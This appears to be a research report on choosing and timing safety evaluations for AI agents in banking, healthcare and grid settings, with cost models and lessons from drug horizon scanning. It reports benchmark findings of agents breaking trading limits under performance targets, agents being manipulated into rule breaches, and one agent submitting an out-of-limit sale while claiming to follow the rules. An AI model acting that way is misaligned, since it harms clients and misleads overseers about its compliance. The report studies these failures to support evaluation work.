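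The most informative public test of unsafe decisions by financial agents mainly covers settings where agents are likely to be deployed late. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) contains 828 cases in which an agent manages a portfolio, quotes prices to traders, advises or lends to customers, sets wages, or sets prices on an online platform. The limits on the agent's decisions come from real rules, such as a cap on how much of a fund can go into one asset. Large firms probably won't let agents decide trades before 2030, and the cases don't focus on refunds, account changes or payments to suppliers.

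The test's design is still worth copying. For each decision, Ling and colleagues varied where the pressure to break a rule came from. In one version the user asks the agent to break it, in another a manager or client pushes for it, and in a third the agent only has a target to meet. None of the eight models broke the portfolio cap when a user asked them to, so all eight would have passed a test made up only of such requests. When the models had only a target for returns, one model broke the cap in 92% of cases and another in 94%.

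The team also ran agents for 30 periods and raised their target every ten periods. All eight models obeyed the portfolio cap for the first ten periods. In the next ten, an average of 87.5% of their actions broke it, while matched agents with a fixed target never broke it. This is a harsh test, because no legal trade could meet the later targets, but a manager might set such a target without realising it. A bank that tested its agent once and then raised its targets every quarter could miss the same change in behaviour.

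*FinVault* (2026) comes closer to everyday transactions. Yang, Li and colleagues built 31 simulated financial workflows, four of them for payments and settlement, and tested whether someone could manipulate an agent into breaking the rules. They judged success by changes in the simulated bank's records, not by what the agent wrote. The attempts succeeded between 6.7% and 50.0% of the time, depending on the model. But most of the 963 test cases are attacks, and the 107 ordinary requests are used to check for false alarms. We can therefore learn little from the results about mistakes that nobody provokes, such as paying the right invoice twice.

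More recent models still make serious errors in trading. In *ReguSim* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, one agent noted that a price was 15.4% higher and that the rules allowed a move of only 10%. It then submitted a sale at that price and claimed to be following the rules.

Other finance tests examine only what a model writes. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) turns court judgments and professional ethics cases into harmful requests, and *FinGuard* (2026) checks whether questions and answers break financial rules. These tests are useful for chatbots, but a model that refuses to explain invoice fraud might still pay a fraudulent invoice.

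τ-bench may be the closest public test for refunds and account changes. In it, agents serve simulated customers while following a company's rules. Hudson lists versions for shops, airlines and banks. τ-bench mainly measures whether the agent resolves the request correctly. An evaluation of account changes would also need many simulated customers who pretend to be someone else.

### Healthcare and infrastructure

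Healthcare administration has better coverage, but evaluation builders have concentrated on the same work. In April 2026, *HealthAdminBench* offered 60 tasks on insurance authorisation, 60 on denied claims and 15 on ordering medical equipment. A month later, *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) added tests of the same kind of authorisation request, from both the hospital's side and the insurer's, and of nurses' follow-up work with patients. Neither covered scheduling, which agents are likely to take over sooner. In July, Hasan and colleagues and Vatanparvar and colleagues both published tests of scheduling agents. Builders may not know what others are working on until it is published.

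The two administrative benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent finishes the work correctly, though some tasks involve safety, such as noticing an invalid document and refusing to send the order. The best agent that Chen and colleagues tested completed 28.0% of tasks, and the rate fell to 3.8% when agents had to do all of them in one session. A hospital could learn from these results that agents do worse in long sessions, but not which errors would hurt patients.

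*BABA-Bench* (2026) focuses more on how an agent gets its result. In one case, an agent helps a patient who has two kinds of public insurance get a new walker. It has to find out which plan pays, obtain a prescription, order the walker, and get the patient's permission before acting. The agent can fail by not getting the walker or by getting it improperly. The distinction matters because some actions, such as releasing records to the wrong party, are irreversible. The benchmark covers the work of patients' advocates, so a hospital would have to adapt it for its own staff.

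At least two public tests are relevant to infrastructure, and both mainly measure ability. Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition that the French grid operator RTE first held in 2019, tests whether AI controllers can keep a simulated grid running. It suits specialised controllers better than agents that read messages and use office software, and agents are unlikely to control the public grid before 2030. IBM's AssetOpsBench (2025) tests agents on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers, which is closer to what utilities could use agents for soon. Neither measures how often a tired control-room operator accepts an agent's bad advice.

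### The stages of building one

Build time is the number of months between starting an evaluation and having one whose results can be trusted. Teams rarely publish it, but ARPA-H's heart-care programme plans to start its first independent tests nine months in. Ling and colleagues say they consulted the financial regulations behind their test on 1 July 2026. They published in November, so the work took at least four months, and probably more if they started before July.

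Staffing is better documented. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, grades answers to health questions, and 262 doctors helped build its 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 scoring criteria. OpenAI's GDPval, published that September, tests models on producing documents such as reports and spreadsheets. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each. Doing every task once would take about 9,200 hours, or five years for one person working full-time. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that would cost over $900,000, not counting task review or model testing. An evaluation of a single setting can be far smaller, but it needs most of the same stages.

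Building an evaluation starts with describing the harm. *HealthAdminBench* based its simulated software on more than 100 hours of watching hospital staff work. Ling and colleagues wrote a specification by hand for each of 53 combinations of role, rule and source of pressure. Court cases can save some of this effort. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, bases its tests of agents on documented legal cases. But those cases mostly record what people did wrong. Courts have not yet dealt with many of the ways an agent might misread a clinic's calendar, and a forecast is most useful for settings where no such history exists.

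Builders then need experts, who are often the same people the hospital or bank can't spare. *FinGuard* shows how much time even a simple task can take. Three financial experts each labelled 1,050 question-answer pairs and agreed at first on 86.9%. They then revised 108 labels and discarded 30 cases they couldn't settle. At five minutes per judgment, the labelling would have taken each expert almost 90 hours, not counting the discussions that followed.

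Building a realistic environment is probably what takes the most work when evaluating an agent that uses software. Chen and colleagues wrote about 115,000 lines of code to imitate 20 healthcare applications, including rules about who may review a case and 29 stages a case can be in. They also wrote a handbook of 1,290 documents for the agent to consult. *HealthAdminBench* needed four simulated systems, including a fax portal, and left out features such as login timeouts. Both teams released their work, so someone who wants to test another hospital task could add to these environments instead of writing a new one, which might save months.

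Scoring is much quicker when software can check the result than when someone has to read it. Code handles 1,177 of the 1,698 checks in *HealthAdminBench*, such as whether a form contains the right diagnosis. A language model judges the other 521, and its verdicts matched the reference judgments on 93.3% of a sample of 60. Ling and colleagues used a model to judge whether agents understated bad news, but its verdicts matched people's only 77.1% of the time and it tended to miss violations. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes how to test for this problem directly by inserting known faults into an agent's actions and checking whether the judge detects them.

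A validity check assesses whether the finished test resembles the real work. Two specialists with decades of combined experience reviewed 40 of the 135 tasks in *HealthAdminBench*. They found missing steps, such as confirming that a patient was eligible, and the team corrected similar tasks throughout the benchmark. Without this review, an agent could have learned to pass while skipping a step that hospitals require.

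Build time ends there, but the evaluation does no good until someone uses it. Hudson says a bank can't run its own tests on a model until the supplier has passed security checks and agreed how to handle the bank's data. Banks may also overlook a new test if they rely on combined scores. Hudson weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the best models, how many recent models have taken it, and how recent those models are. A test that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. A new payments evaluation that few suppliers had run would therefore get almost no weight, however good it was. Hudson acknowledges this limitation.

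### What a small budget does to a warning

People building an evaluation may drop scenarios that would have revealed a danger if they run short of money. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models how such omissions delay the discovery that an AI system has become dangerously capable. The model extends *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which considered how governments should respond when limited testing makes new systems look safer than they are.

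The model measures a task's difficulty as METR does, by how long a person would need. It assumes that the length of task AI can complete half the time doubles about every seven months, and that a task twice as long costs twice as much to test. A full evaluation includes everything from tasks the AI completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time, with the same number of tasks, *r*, for each doubling in length. If the shortest task takes *a* hours and the longest takes *L*, the total cost is proportional to

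*r*(*L* − *a*) / ln 2.

When the budget covers only a fraction *f* of that cost, the builder drops the longest tasks first, and the longest remaining task takes *a* + *f*(*L* − *a*) hours. If the full evaluation runs from one-hour tasks (*a* = 1) to 64-hour tasks (*L* = 64), a budget of half the full cost covers tasks of up to 32.5 hours, and a budget of a tenth covers tasks of up to 7.3 hours.

Bova simulated running such evaluations every three months from 2025 to 2030 and compared two ways of reading the results. The usual way is to add up the tasks an AI completes, weighting harder ones more, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On a tight budget, the hardest tasks are missing, so the total stays too low and the alarm comes late or never. The other way is to fit a curve to how the AI's success falls as tasks get longer, then estimate the length at which it succeeds half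 the time. In the simulations, this method detected AI passing the danger level (tasks of about two weeks) without delay, even on a small budget.

The curve's advantage may be smaller in practice. The simulated results came from the same family of curves that Bova fitted to them. The simulated curves also all had the same steepness, while the steepness of the real curves varied considerably. The model covers the cost of running ability tests but not the time needed to build safety tests. Bova suggests adding research time and staff budgets later.

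Someone building a hospital evaluation on a small budget will be tempted to keep the short calls about rescheduling an eye test and drop the long ones about a patient who has two conditions and must see three departments. If the agent then passes every scenario, the builder may not notice that the dangerous ones are missing. Recording how difficult each scenario is would at least make the gap visible.

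### How much AI speeds up the work

Language models already write many of the test cases. Ling and colleagues had one model draft each case and another score it out of 16 for realism and clarity. Low-scoring drafts went back for revision, and the researchers reviewed the rest. Yang and colleagues had experts write the original attacks, a model write variations, and security experts check the results. In both projects, people still decided what to test and which cases to keep.

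The drafts can be poor, though. Chen and colleagues combined a model's drafts with human work to produce 523 tasks, of which 172 passed the checks required before human review. They kept 75, about one in seven of the original tasks. They cut some tasks to keep the longest and most varied ones, not because of errors. Wang and colleagues also found that many automatically generated benchmarks cover simpler fragments of work than benchmarks written by people.

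AI assistance can also limit which models a test covers. Ling and colleagues used a Claude model as the judge and tested no Claude models, partly to avoid bias towards the judge's own model family. A bank that uses Claude would have to run the test itself, preferably with a different judge.

None of these teams measured how much time AI saved. The table gives rough estimates of how long it takes to build an evaluation of one setting, such as account changes at a bank. The estimates are for stages done one after another, so a team that overlaps them could finish sooner.

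| Stage | Built from scratch, with little AI help | Existing environment, with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the harm | 1–2 months | 1 month |
| Recruiting experts | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
| Building the environment | 2–4 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Writing and scoring scenarios | 1–2 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Checking validity | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
| **Total** | **6–12 months** | **4–7 months** |

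Most of the time saved comes from using AI to write code and drafts. AI can write a simulated booking system much faster than a programming team, but it can't make a hospital's triage nurses available sooner. Work that needs experts could therefore take up more than half of the remaining time. A builder who starts from scratch in December 2026 would finish between June and December 2027, just before or just as many of these agents arrive, so build time should affect which evaluations are started first.

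### How long a finished evaluation stays useful

A benchmark is no longer useful for comparing leading models once most of them score above 90%, which can take years or months. HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, came out in July 2021, and the best models passed 90% in about three years. Scores on GDPval rose faster. Hua and colleagues cite OpenAI's initial result, in which experts rated 47.6% of the best model's work as at least equal to a professional's. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

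On some safety tests, the best agents already score near the maximum when the test is released. In the clinical safety part of Vatanparvar and colleagues' test, the leading agents passed 97–99% of conversations, while the weakest failed about one in six. A hospital could use these results to reject the weakest agents but would struggle to choose among the best.

Such a test is worth keeping even if every supplier's agent passes 99% of its conversations. If a hospital's agent takes 5,000 calls a week, a 1% failure rate means 50 unsafe conversations every week. The most common failure that Vatanparvar and colleagues found was recognising that a patient was suicidal but not giving a crisis hotline number. A hospital could run the same conversations after every software update to check whether this failure has become more common.

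Developers can also make a public test less useful by training on it. *HealthAdminBench* reports that training an openly available model on 100 tasks raised its success rate on unseen tasks by 23 percentage points, putting it 14 points above the best commercial agent. The model may have become better at hospital paperwork, but it was trained and tested in the same simulated systems, and a real hospital's software would look different. Builders can make a test last longer by keeping some scenarios private and replacing them regularly, as the general benchmark LiveBench does with new problems each month. Experts have to spend time writing the replacements, so keeping an evaluation useful for three years may require three years of funding.

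## How should evaluation builders turn forecasts into priorities?

Someone with a forecast can start building an evaluation now or wait until agents are deployed. The forecast is worth acting on only if starting now works out better on average than waiting. That depends on how soon agents might be deployed, how long the evaluation takes to build and how much harm it would prevent. A simple rule can combine these factors, but it is only an illustration and nobody has tested it on real decisions.

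### What an early start saves

Suppose agents will arrive in a setting in *T* months, and an evaluation for that setting takes *L* months to build. If the builder waits for the agents to arrive before starting, the agents will be in use without an evaluation for *L* months. Starting now shortens that gap by min(*T*, *L*) months, the smaller of the two numbers. If the agents arrive after the evaluation is finished, there is no gap, so the early start removes all *L* months. If they arrive sooner, the gap is *L* − *T* months, so the early start removes *T* months. For an evaluation that takes nine months to build, starting now shortens the gap by nine months if agents arrive in a year, but by only three if they arrive in three months.

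To put this in money, let *h* be the expected loss in each month of unevaluated use, and *r* the share of that loss an evaluation would prevent. The evaluation costs *c*. A builder who waits also pays *c* if agents arrive, so the early start wastes money only if they don't arrive within the planning horizon, *H*. The value of starting now is therefore

*r* × *h* × E[min(*T*, *L*), counted only if *T* ≤ *H*] − *c* × P(*T* > *H*),

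where E is an average weighted by probability and P is a probability.

Where agents have already arrived, such as in customer service at banks, *T* and the saving are both zero, because "now" and "at arrival" are the same day. The evaluation may still be urgent, since each month of delay allows *r* × *h* of preventable harm, but establishing that doesn't require a forecast. Builders should compare these settings by the harm an evaluation would prevent from now on, and use the rule only where agents have yet to arrive.

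The table applies the rule to three invented cases, with a horizon of 24 months, *r* = 0.2 and money in millions of dollars. In the first case, agents pay suppliers' bills below a limit. In the third, they handle grid dispatch (choosing which power stations run and how much each generates).

| | Small payments | Insurance authorisation | Grid dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time, *L* | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
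| Loss per month, *h* | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Cost, *c* | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Possible arrival | Month 3 (60%), month 12 (30%) | Month 12 (50%), month 20 (20%) | Month 20 (15%) |
| No arrival within 24 months | 10% | 30% | 85% |
| Average months saved | 4.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| **Value of starting now** | **0.85** | **1.44** | **4.1** |

For payments, the average saving is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.5 months. Multiplying by *r* and *h* gives 0.9, and subtracting the expected waste (0.1 × 0.5) leaves 0.85. Payments agents are the most likely to arrive, but they will probably come too soon for an early start to help much. Although grid dispatch is the least likely to arrive, it ranks first because each month without an evaluation would be so harmful.

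That result depends heavily on *h*. If the monthly loss from grid agents were $3 million instead of $10 million, the value would fall to about 0.35 and grid dispatch would rank last. Grid dispatch ranks first only if *h* is above about $5 million. For payments, a builder can estimate *h* from ordinary records. If agents make a million payments a month and one in 10,000 goes wrong and loses $10,000, *h* is $1 million. For the grid, if a major blackout costs $1 billion, a 1% chance each month that an agent causes one gives $10 million, and a 0.3% chance gives $3 million. Before agents have run a grid, nobody has data that could distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.3% chance.

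If AI help cut the grid evaluation's build time from 18 months to six, the value of starting now would fall from 4.1 to about 0.5, because the builder could start later with little loss. The best start date may also lie between now and the agents' arrival. If grid agents arrive in month 20, a builder who needs 18 months can start in month two and still be ready.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each setting as if it had no existing tests. Public benchmarks already cover insurance authorisation, though they mostly measure ability. If those benchmarks let hospitals catch half of what a new evaluation would catch, *r* for the new evaluation falls to 0.1 and its value falls from 1.44 to 0.60, which is lower than the value of an evaluation for payments.

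*r* also has to include the chance that somebody acts on the result. An *r* of 0.2 could mean that the evaluation would expose the faults behind half of the losses and 40% of organisations would fix those faults or delay deployment. If only 10% would, *r* is 0.05 and all three values fall below $0.2 million. A builder could learn more about that percentage by asking ten hospitals what they would do with a bad score than by improving the arrival forecast.

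An evaluation that is ready too early may become outdated. If insurance agents arrive in month 20, the evaluation will have been ready for eight months, and newer agents may fail in ways it doesn't cover. If it lost a fifth of its usefulness in that case, the value would fall only from 1.44 to 1.34, so this risk is a weak reason to delay here. It matters more when the gap is several years, unless software can generate fresh tasks, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends.

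Use also grows after agents arrive, but the rule assumes a constant monthly loss. *Estimating Future Health Technology Diffusion Using Expert Beliefs* offers a way to estimate this growth. It uses experts' forecasts of uptake to fit the Bass model, in which some people adopt a product independently and others copy them. Growth would raise the value of the payments evaluation. If payments agents arrive in month three, an early start prevents losses in the seventh to ninth months of their use, when use is likely to be higher than in the first three.

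Evaluations can also share parts. A simulated bank built to test agents that make payments could also be used to test agents that change customers' accounts. If each kind of agent has a 30% chance of not being deployed, and the two outcomes are independent, the simulated bank has a 9% chance of being wasted. But if one regulation could block both kinds, that chance could be as high as 30%.

### Can published risk rankings supply the missing numbers?

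Several groups have published methods for ranking AI risks, which are a possible source for *h*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such exercise, a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged how severe the harm from 24 risks might be by 2030 and how vulnerable 14 sectors were. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

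The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. The rankings also depended on what experts were asked. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when they picked the three risks that worried them most, but 20th by rated severity. A builder's attention to this risk, which includes a clerk approving whatever an agent proposes, could therefore depend on which list they read.

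The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. With those precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 21% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks rated higher at the start can fall by more, so these differences are an imperfect guide to *r*.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to including time. It sorts risks by their potential consequences and by urgency, which depends partly on how long people have left to intervene. It recommends assessment before deployment for risks that are both urgent and potentially widespread, and long-term monitoring where harm builds up gradually and there is more time. It sets no numerical thresholds, and whether there is enough time depends on how long the evaluation takes to build as well as when agents arrive.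 If agents are expected to reach the grid in 20 months and the evaluation takes 18 months to build, work has to start within two months for the evaluation to be ready in time.

Other methods score agents that already exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether people can reverse its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so that good scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger. This is sensible for deciding how closely to control an agent but nearly useless for choosing between evaluations. An agent gets a 3 if it has full authority to carry out transactions or if it handles regulated data such as medical records, so the payments and insurance agents would tie in the top tier.

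Finer scales also have problems. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores agents in finance from 1 to 10 for impact and from 1 to 5 for autonomy, and adds a score for tool complexity. Level 4 on its autonomy scale, where staff see exceptions but nobody reviews routine actions, fits the agent that approves every refund under $500. However, its example of the highest impact is an agent that can write to a trading system without human confirmation, so the scores partly count autonomy twice. *VITAL* (2026), a method for agents in clinical trials, multiplies an autonomy score by factors for reversibility, transparency and the effect on patients. A builder can't subtract the cost of an evaluation from a score like this, because the score isn't in dollars.

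*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates, in dollars, the expected harm from releasing an AI model, and separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds. *h* needs the same separation. If clerks already send $600,000 a month to the wrong suppliers and agents would send $1 million, then keeping the agents out prevents only $400,000 of losses a month, while fixing them could prevent more. The paper's dollar values are illustrative, and its stated next step is to replace its assumptions with historical data.

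Builders will probably have to estimate *h* themselves, give a range and check whether the ranking changes within it. They should also publish the settings they rejected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework only 10% for how it prioritised severe and probable risks. The framework stated a general preference for high-risk areas, but did not list the scenarios it had considered or justify its choice among them.

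### Signals that share a cause

The other uncertain input is the probability of each arrival date. Builders will usually have several signals for a setting, and the easiest mistake is to count one event several times because several signals reflect it.

In a hypothetical record of 100 past settings, agents arrived within two years in 20. A start-up had raised money in 12 of those 20 settings (60%) and in 16 of the other 80 (20%), so this signal was three times as common where agents arrived. Agents arrived in 12 of the 28 settings with the signal, so a new setting with it has a 43% chance of getting agents within two years, compared with 20% for settings in general.

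Suppose that new public tools and news stories have the same record. Someone who treats the three signals as independent will triple the odds for each one. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and end at 6.75, a probability of 87%. But if one start-up raised the money, published the tool and sent out the press release, the three signals may always appear together. If they do, the second and third add no information, and the probability is still 43%.

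Builders can avoid most of this error by grouping signals by their cause and counting each group once. A regulator's consultation and a funding round would usually belong in different groups, although the regulator may be reacting to the start-up that raised the money. With enough past cases, builders would do better to count how often the whole combination of signals preceded an arrival. Few such records exist for agents, so for now builders will have to use judgement to group the signals.

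Agents can also enter several areas at about the same time because of a shared cause. A new rule on who pays for agents' mistakes could open payments, refunds and small loans to them within months of one another, leaving builders short of three evaluations at once. Saeri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if those risks were independent, but no higher than the largest single estimate, about 21%, if they always occurred together.

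### Building in stages

It makes sense for a builder to start with the work that is cheap but slow, such as describing the harm and recruiting experts. The builder can then wait for a trigger, a specific event chosen in advance, before paying for the rest.

For grid dispatch, suppose the first stage takes six months and costs $0.2 million, leaving 12 months and $1.3 million for the second. The trigger might be a grid operator's tender for an agent that issues dispatch instructions. Suppose this tender appears by month eight in 80% of the cases where agents arrive in month 20, and in 10% of the cases where they don't arrive. If agents do arrive in month 20, a tender by month eight leaves enough time to finish the evaluation, which saves all 18 months. Without the tender, the first stage still saves six.

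The average saving is 0.15 × (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 6) = 2.34 months, slightly less than the 2.7 from building everything now. But the expected waste falls from $1.28 million to $0.28 million, because the builder rarely pays for the second stage unless agents are coming. The table gives the resulting values in millions of dollars:

| Monthly loss from grid agents | Build everything now | Build in stages |
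|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| $3 million | 0.35 | 1.1 |

Staging helps most when the builder is unsure about *h*. If *h* is $3 million a month, staging roughly triples the value of the grid dispatch evaluation and makes it a higher priority than building the payments evaluation immediately. At that level of harm, staging is better than building everything now even if the trigger catches only 8% of arrivals. If *h* is $10 million a month, the trigger has to catch at least 72%, so a builder who is confident that the harm would be very large should not wait for an unreliable trigger.

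News of a sale would come far too late to trigger a 12-month second stage if the buyer moved as fast as Cigna did. Builders also need to decide when to stop, or they may keep paying for an evaluation because they have already spent so much on it. The following triggers are examples:

| Setting | Start the next stage if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments | A large bank's pilot lets agents pay bills without individual approval | Banks restore approvals after a loss |
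| Insurance authorisation | A records supplier lets agents submit requests through the new standard interface | Insurers refuse requests that staff haven't checked |
| Grid dispatch | An operator issues a tender, or a standards body proposes to relax its staffing rules | Neither happens within 24 months |

Forecasts can also guide the second stage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends testing each situation as often as it is likely to come up in use. This makes the overall score more realistic, but it can leave dangerous cases too rare to measure. If 1% of a clinic's calls are urgent, a test of 1,000 calls would include only ten urgent ones. A builder could instead include 300 urgent calls, report their results separately, and give them a weight of 1% in the overall score.

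### How health services do it

Health services have faced the same problem with new medicines for decades. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether the public health service should pay for a treatment, a process called health technology assessment. An appraisal normally takes at least 245 days, so NICE needs to know about a medicine well before doctors can prescribe it.

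A separate centre, the Innovation Observatory, does the forecasting, which health services call horizon scanning. It follows clinical trials, news and companies' plans to find medicines three to five years from approval. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Observatory first sent NICE a short notice about a medicine, when approval seemed likely within three years, and later a full briefing. The briefing came 17 to 20 months before expected approval until November 2021, when the two bodies extended this to as much as 24 months. NICE therefore gets up to three times as much warning as its shortest standard appraisal needs.

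Even so, some of this work is wasted. Of 693 medicines and uses that the Observatory sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021, about 20% had been suspended or terminated by November 2021. The main reasons were company decisions, such as withdrawing an application for approval or declining to give NICE evidence. NICE sent back another 4%, usually because the Observatory had sent them too early.

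Sweden's system has a clearer trigger for starting a full report. *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden* (Eriksson, Wettermark and colleagues, 2017) describes how a small team screens new medicines every quarter against criteria such as the number of patients, the severity of the disease and the likely cost. Experts write short comments, and the team draws up a shortlist. It starts a full report on a shortlisted medicine only when the manufacturer applies for approval.

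Eriksson, von Euler and colleagues, in *Did we see it Coming?*, tested how well the shortlist worked. The Swedish system had prioritised 71 of the 253 new medicines that went through the European regulator between 2010 and 2015. Based on sales in the second year after approval, 21 of the 253 had a large economic impact, and the system had prioritised 16 of these, or 76%. Only 22.5% of the medicines it prioritised had a large impact, but that is almost three times the 8% expected from choosing at random.

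An earlier British test had similar results. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared the national scanning centre's predictions with experts' opinions three to five years later. The centre had identified 71% of the technologies that the experts judged important, though there were so few of these that the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 92%. Its predictions that a technology would be important were right only 14% of the time, but its predictions that one would be unimportant were right 98% of the time.

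Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a builder does after each one. If agents would arrive after the evaluation is finished, building it now breaks even when the probability of arrival is

*c* / (*c* + *r* × *h* × *L*).

For the invented cases, this threshold is 22% for payments, 25% for insurance authorisation and 4% for grid dispatch, or 12% for the grid if *h* is $3 million. An alarm that is right 22.5% of the time, like Sweden's, would barely justify the payments evaluation and wouldn't justify the insurance one, but it would justify a cheap first stage for any of the three. The Swedish system is staged in a similar way, with a short expert comment on many medicines and a full report on few.

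Both tests measured whether a medicine became important, but builders also need to know when agents will arrive. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared companies' predicted approval dates with the actual ones. Only 24% of the predictions were right to within a month. Of those made more than two years ahead, 20% were right and 67% were too early. Predictions made within two years were only slightly better, at about 27%. Companies did better at predicting when they would apply for approval (44%), probably because they partly control that date, while a regulator decides the approval date. Forecasts of agents' arrival may be even less accurate, because a hospital or bank can change its plans at any time and publishes far less than a drug regulator.

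The ranking in the invented example could reverse if the forecast dates are too early. If every arrival comes six months later than forecast, the value of starting the payments evaluation now rises from 0.85 to 1.57, because the builder has more time to prepare. Insurance authorisation falls to 0.80. Grid agents would arrive in month 26, just outside the 24-month horizon, so the rule counts the whole cost as wasted and the value drops from 4.1 to −1.5. Extending the horizon to 30 months restores it to 4.1. A builder should therefore try several horizons and distrust any ranking that depends on whether agents arrive just before or after the cut-off.

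The amount of use is also hard to predict. A study of six reviews by an American body that assesses drug prices found that the body's estimates of uptake were 7.4 to 54 times too high, according to Healthcare Economist, a blog whose author worked for the study's funder. In some reviews, the body had assumed that insurers would do nothing to limit use. A forecast of *h* could likewise be too high if forecasters assumed that every bank would let its agents act without approval.

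Health services make the final choice by judgment rather than by formula. In a draft manual, NICE (2026) lists six criteria: the effects on budgets, on services and on the population, the quality of the evidence, health inequalities, and environmental sustainability. Its board marks each as positive, negative, neutral or unclear, discusses the trade-offs and votes. NICE rejects fixed weights because the importance of a criterion varies. For example, the common cold affects far more people than motor neurone disease but harms each of them far less. The rule for evaluations avoids that problem by estimating total loss, but a board could still catch what the rule leaves out, such as harm that falls mostly on patients who don't speak English.

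NICE also publishes its reasons and will reconsider a rejected topic after six months if new information answers the original objection. Evaluation builders could copy both practices, but they should be more careful about copying NICE's scope. Under its manual, NICE normally excludes scheduling tools, on the grounds that they don't benefit patients directly, and considers medical software only after a regulator has approved it. The first limit could exclude an agent that rebooks cancer patients, and the second would leave no time to build an evaluation before the agent was on sale.

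### Scoring the forecasts afterwards

Health forecasters have often scored themselves generously. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) revisited predictions experts made in 2001 about the next 20 years. New panels, which included some of the original experts, judged 15 of the 17 close to correct or at least in the right direction. But a prediction that an innovation was 40% likely could count as "close to correct" if it hadn't happened and research was continuing. The original experts had also missed three important innovations.

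Becker's Hospital Review's *Health technology predictions are 75 percent accurate, study finds* reports that five of 20 predictions by the American research organisation ECRI were wrong. ECRI Institute (2015) says it compared the old forecasts with its own updated ones, so the 75% measures how often its forecasts stayed the same rather than how often they came true.

In a preliminary analysis, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, found that 31% of the devices, tests and other technologies identified by Spain's scanning programme later had a full assessment, and that the programme had identified all of these three years earlier. This is an encouraging amount of warning, but the figures don't show how many assessed technologies the programme missed.

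A stricter method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if agents arrived and 0 if they didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if agents arrive and 0.7² = 0.49 if they don't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. In the invented example, the forecast chances of arrival within 24 months were 90%, 70% and 15%. If the payments and insurance agents arrive in that time and the grid agents don't, the average score is about 0.04. Using the 20% base rate for every setting would give an average of 0.44.

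Forecasters should score their forecasts at several dates, such as six, 12 and 24 months. Suppose a forecast gives month three as the most likely date for payments agents to arrive, and they arrive in month 12. Scored only at 24 months, the forecast would look excellent, even though its most likely date was nine months early. That error matters because evaluation builders with three months to prepare would need a different plan from those with 12.

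Forecasts of unlikely arrivals take much longer to score. Suppose a forecaster gives ten settings a 15% chance each and agents arrive in none of them. This would happen 20% of the time if the true chance were 15%, and 66% of the time if it were 4%, the break-even point for grid dispatch. Ten results are weak evidence about whether such evaluations are worth starting. Groups that forecast agent deployment would learn faster if they used the same list of settings and pooled their results. Health forecasters can't easily do this because horizon scanning still has no standard way to report how it selects and prioritises technologies, according to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*.

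Experience alone may not improve forecasts. *Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure* (Linnér, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) scored about ten years of Stockholm drug-spending forecasts and found no improvement over time. Fresh information helped far more. For individual drug groups, forecasts made early in a year explained 58% of the variation in how spending changed that year, while those made a year earlier explained only 5%. The largest error came in 2014, when new hepatitis C drugs spread much faster than expected. An evaluation builder should therefore update the forecast just before paying for each stage, and keep the old version so it can still be scored.

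Early warnings can also reduce the impact they predict, as Simpson and colleagues point out for health services. When organisations don't deploy agents as forecast, the forecaster should record why, and distinguish settings where organisations lost interest from those where an evaluation deterred them.

Builders should also score the other inputs by recording how long each evaluation took, what it cost, who changed a decision because of it and what losses followed. In the invented example, the grid's rank depended mostly on the estimated monthly loss, and even perfect predictions of arrival dates would not reveal an error in that estimate.

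## When do other ways of choosing evaluations work better?

People who choose evaluations by forecasting deployment settings assume that agents cause harm where organisations have deployed them, and that each setting needs its own test. Several incidents in 2026 contradict the first assumption, because agents caused harm elsewhere. Builders who doubt the second assumption can instead test general behaviour, replay real conversations, or base tests on incidents or legal lists of high-risk uses.

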